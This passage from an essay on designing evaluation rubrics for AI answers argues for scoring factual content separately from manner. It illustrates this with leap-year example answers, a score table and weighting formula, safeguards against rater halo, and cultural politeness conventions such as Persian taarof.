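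Vague criteria can undo the rule. *Autorubric* (2026) advises that each criterion should measure one quality, and gives "The response is accurate and well-written" as a bad example. *Rubricon* (2026), a system that writes rubrics automatically, includes a useful check, which is to name a wrong answer that would pass a criterion and a correct answer that would fail it before adding the criterion. A polite false answer passes "The response sounds professional" and a curt true one may fail, so that criterion belongs under manner.

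### Whether manner is part of competence

Some people would object that a competent adviser knows how to speak to people. A doctor who announces a cancer diagnosis as a joke has the facts right but is still bad at the job. The same may be true of a customer service chatbot that solves problems while insulting customers. On this view, a rubric that leaves the competence score unchanged after an insult defines competence too narrowly.

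Manner is part of competence in many jobs, and a competence score can include it when the task requires a particular manner. When the task doesn't, a combined score hides why a model's rating changed. If a medical model's competence score falls from 4.5 to 3.5 after an update, the developer can't tell whether the model has lost medical knowledge or become curt. The two problems need different fixes, since more medical training won't make a curt model friendlier. If fitting the situation counts as a skill, it should have its own named score, with criteria that specify the situation and audience.

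A named score also makes it easier to see what raters disagree about. In one case in *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people compared two answers. All agreed on which was more direct and which included more qualifications, but five preferred the direct answer overall and two preferred the qualified one. A single score would have recorded their split over which answer was better, but not their agreement about how the answers differed in manner.

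When a rubric scores manner and substance separately, whoever chooses a system can decide how much manner should count instead of accepting weights that the benchmark's designers chose. A hospital, for example, might accept a curt assistant for its laboratory but not for its patients.

### A rude correct answer and a polite wrong one

The leap-year question shows how the choice of rubric can change the result. The rude answer gives the rule about 400 but opens with "Obviously not" and ends with "You could have looked that up." The polite wrong answer is "Great question! Yes, 2100 will be a leap year, because 4 divides it. Enjoy your day!" A third answer is polite and correct but gives no reason: "Thanks for asking! No, 2100 won't be a leap year."

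The first row shows invented scores from a rater who doesn't check the facts. The other rows use a rubric with 7 points for content and 3 for manner.

| | Rude, correct | Polite, correct, no reason | Polite, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single overall score (1–5) | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Says 2100 is not a leap year (5 points) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Gives the rule about 400 (2 points) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Is courteous (2 points) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
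| Is easy to follow (1 point) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Content (out of 7) | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Manner (out of 3) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Sum (out of 10) | 8 | 8 | 3 |

On the single scale, the polite wrong answer scores higher than the rude correct one. Under the split rubric, the rude answer gets full marks for content and the wrong one gets none. Adding the split rubric's scores also puts the rude answer well ahead of the wrong one, but the rude answer and the polite one that lacks a reason both total 8, so the total doesn't show that the first needs politer wording and the second needs more information.

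The sum also depends on the weights. Suppose we convert content and manner into fractions of their maximum and give content a weight of w and manner a weight of 1 − w:

Rude, correct: w × 1 + (1 − w) × ⅓

Polite, wrong: w × 0 + (1 − w) × 1

The rude answer scores higher only if w, the weight given to content, is more than 0.4. A company that gave content 35% of the weight would rank the wrong answer higher even if every rater filled in the form perfectly. A company that needs a single number could require a minimum content score before manner counts at all.

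### Safeguards against leakage

The example assumes that the rater who scores content ignores the insult. The table lists five ways to make that more likely or to check whether it happened. Safeguards marked "Proposed" are plausible, but the studies discussed here don't measure their effect on leakage.

| Safeguard | Status |
|---|---|
| Check claims before reading for tone | Proposed |
| Use different raters for content and manner | Proposed for people; a similar method reduced halo in AI judges |
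| Restate answers in neutral wording | Proposed |
| Give raters calibration examples | Recommended practice; effect on leakage not shown |
| Insert matched pairs | Measures leakage rather than preventing it; researchers have run similar tests on AI judges |

To check claims first, someone lists the factual claims in an answer and looks up each one. For the rude leap-year answer, the list would contain the claim about 2100 and the rule about 400. The rater records a verdict on each claim before seeing the full text and can't later change the verdicts in response to its tone. This would also help with irrelevant answers, which the Cohere raters tended to mark as less factual. The rater still has to read the full answer to notice a missing warning, since a list of claims can't reveal one, and should record the omission as a content fault with a reason.

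*Generating Text from Uniform Meaning Representation* (2025) used the opposite order, to keep the reference text from affecting the fluency score. Annotators judged fluency before seeing the reference, then judged adequacy against it in a separate survey. However, this meant they already knew how well each sentence read when they judged its meaning.

If different raters score content and manner, no rater can carry an impression from one score to the other. The evidence comes from AI judges. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured halo as the correlation that remains between a judge's five sub-scores for an essay after accounting for the essay's quality and the judge's severity. When six cheaper models scored each quality in a separate call, median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models showed a drop. This was an exploratory test in a single-author preprint.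 Trained human raters also showed halo, at 0.36 to 0.59 on two sets of essays, though Sunkavalli warns that such figures vary greatly with the method of calculation.

Separate raters can't solve the whole problem, because the content rater still reads the insult. In Wu and Aji's study, GPT-4 judged accuracy in separate queries and still rated it lower when the grammar was bad. Raters who judge only facts can also be inconsistent for other reasons. *ReproHum #0033-05* (Florescu, Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues, 2025) repeated an earlier evaluation of factuality alone, with two raters who each gave 300 ratings. The overall rates of factual error were similar, but the ranking of the models agreed only weakly with the original.

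Restating an answer in neutral wording removes any insults before the content rater sees it. But the editor may also change the content, for example by correcting a false date or deleting a necessary hedge. A language model used as the editor might correct errors without being asked. Developers could check for this by putting known errors and necessary hedges into some answers, then counting how many remain after editing. The editor should leave a breach alone if it affects what users learn, so neutral wording works best for insults and harmless typos.

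Calibration examples show raters how to apply the rubric before they start rating. The rude and polite leap-year answers would make a good pair, with an explanation of why the rude one gets full marks for content. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend practice rounds in which raters can ask questions, and small pilot studies to find unclear instructions. Raters still differ after training. The trained translators in Freitag and colleagues' study gave total scores up to about 23% above or below the average for German and 29% for Chinese.

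High agreement doesn't prove that a rubric is good, either. Kraus and Kroll recount how researchers classified television violence so strictly that *America's Funniest Home Videos* fell into the same category as a crime series. A rubric that told raters to deduct two accuracy points for rudeness would also produce high agreement.

Matched pairs show whether the other safeguards have worked. A developer takes some answers, writes a plain and a rude version of each with the same content, and mixes them into the normal work so that no rater sees both versions. Leakage is the difference in the average content score:

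leakage = content score of plain versions − content score of rude versions

If raters apply the rubric as intended, the difference should be close to zero. Unlike a regression on votes, this comparison keeps the content fixed. The pairs should include wrong answers as well as correct ones, so the developer can tell harsher raters from less accurate ones. The developer can also test the reverse by changing a fact and checking whether the manner score falls.

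An audit with only 50 ratings each of plain and rude versions could miss a serious effect of rudeness on content scores. Suppose 90% of plain versions receive full marks for content, but only 85% of rude ones do. A developer would need about 680 independent ratings of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level.

### Whose conventions apply

A rubric that scores manner must also specify whose manners apply. The *taarof* figures come from *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025), in which 84.5% of Llama 3's answers were polite according to a metric but only 41.7% were in line with Persian custom. At least 42.8% of the answers must therefore have been polite by the metric's standard and wrong by the Persian one.

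In one of their scenarios, an Iranian taxi driver tells a passenger, "Be my guest this time." Thanking him warmly and accepting sounds polite in English, but the passenger should insist on paying. A general rule to refuse offers wouldn't work either. When an employee brings a traditional drink from their own culture to a meeting, the boss may seem disrespectful if he declines it.

Gohari Sadr and colleagues also had 33 people respond to 30 scenarios. In those that called for *taarof*, native Persian speakers gave the expected response 81.8% of the time, people who had learned Persian through their family 60.0%, and non-Iranians 42.3%. Each group had only 11 people, and they wrote their own responses rather than rating a chatbot's. Still, someone who wouldn't think to refuse the free ride probably wouldn't mark a chatbot down for accepting it. Even the native speakers didn't give the expected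 response almost a fifth of the time, so a rubric with one correct response per situation can be too strict.

When the researchers translated the scenarios into Persian, the share of expected responses from DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6% to 68.6%. An audit in English could therefore misrepresent how the model treats Persian-speaking users.

The three-class rule still works across cultures, but raters need to know the local convention. If a chatbot tells a tourist that the driver's offer means the ride is free, it has given false advice and should lose content marks. If the user asked it to play an Iranian passenger and it accepts the ride, it has failed the task. If it gives correct train times but accepts a user's compliment too directly, the breach is only one of form.

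*Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization* (2024) makes a similar distinction for translation errors. It classes register, spelling and awkward style as language-specific, and the rule against omitting information as common to all languages. A developer can often use the same content criteria in several countries, but people who know the local conventions should write and apply the criteria for manner. They are also less likely to mistake a dialect for bad grammar.

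Local raters sometimes disagree, and averaging their scores can hide a real difference. Kraus and Kroll distinguish disagreement caused by mistakes, which researchers should resolve, from disagreement that reflects people's experiences and beliefs, which they should keep. If two raters disagree about whether 2100 is a leap year, one of them is wrong. But if older users find a reply too familiar and younger ones don't, both groups may be right about how it sounds to them, and the developer should report their manner scores separately.
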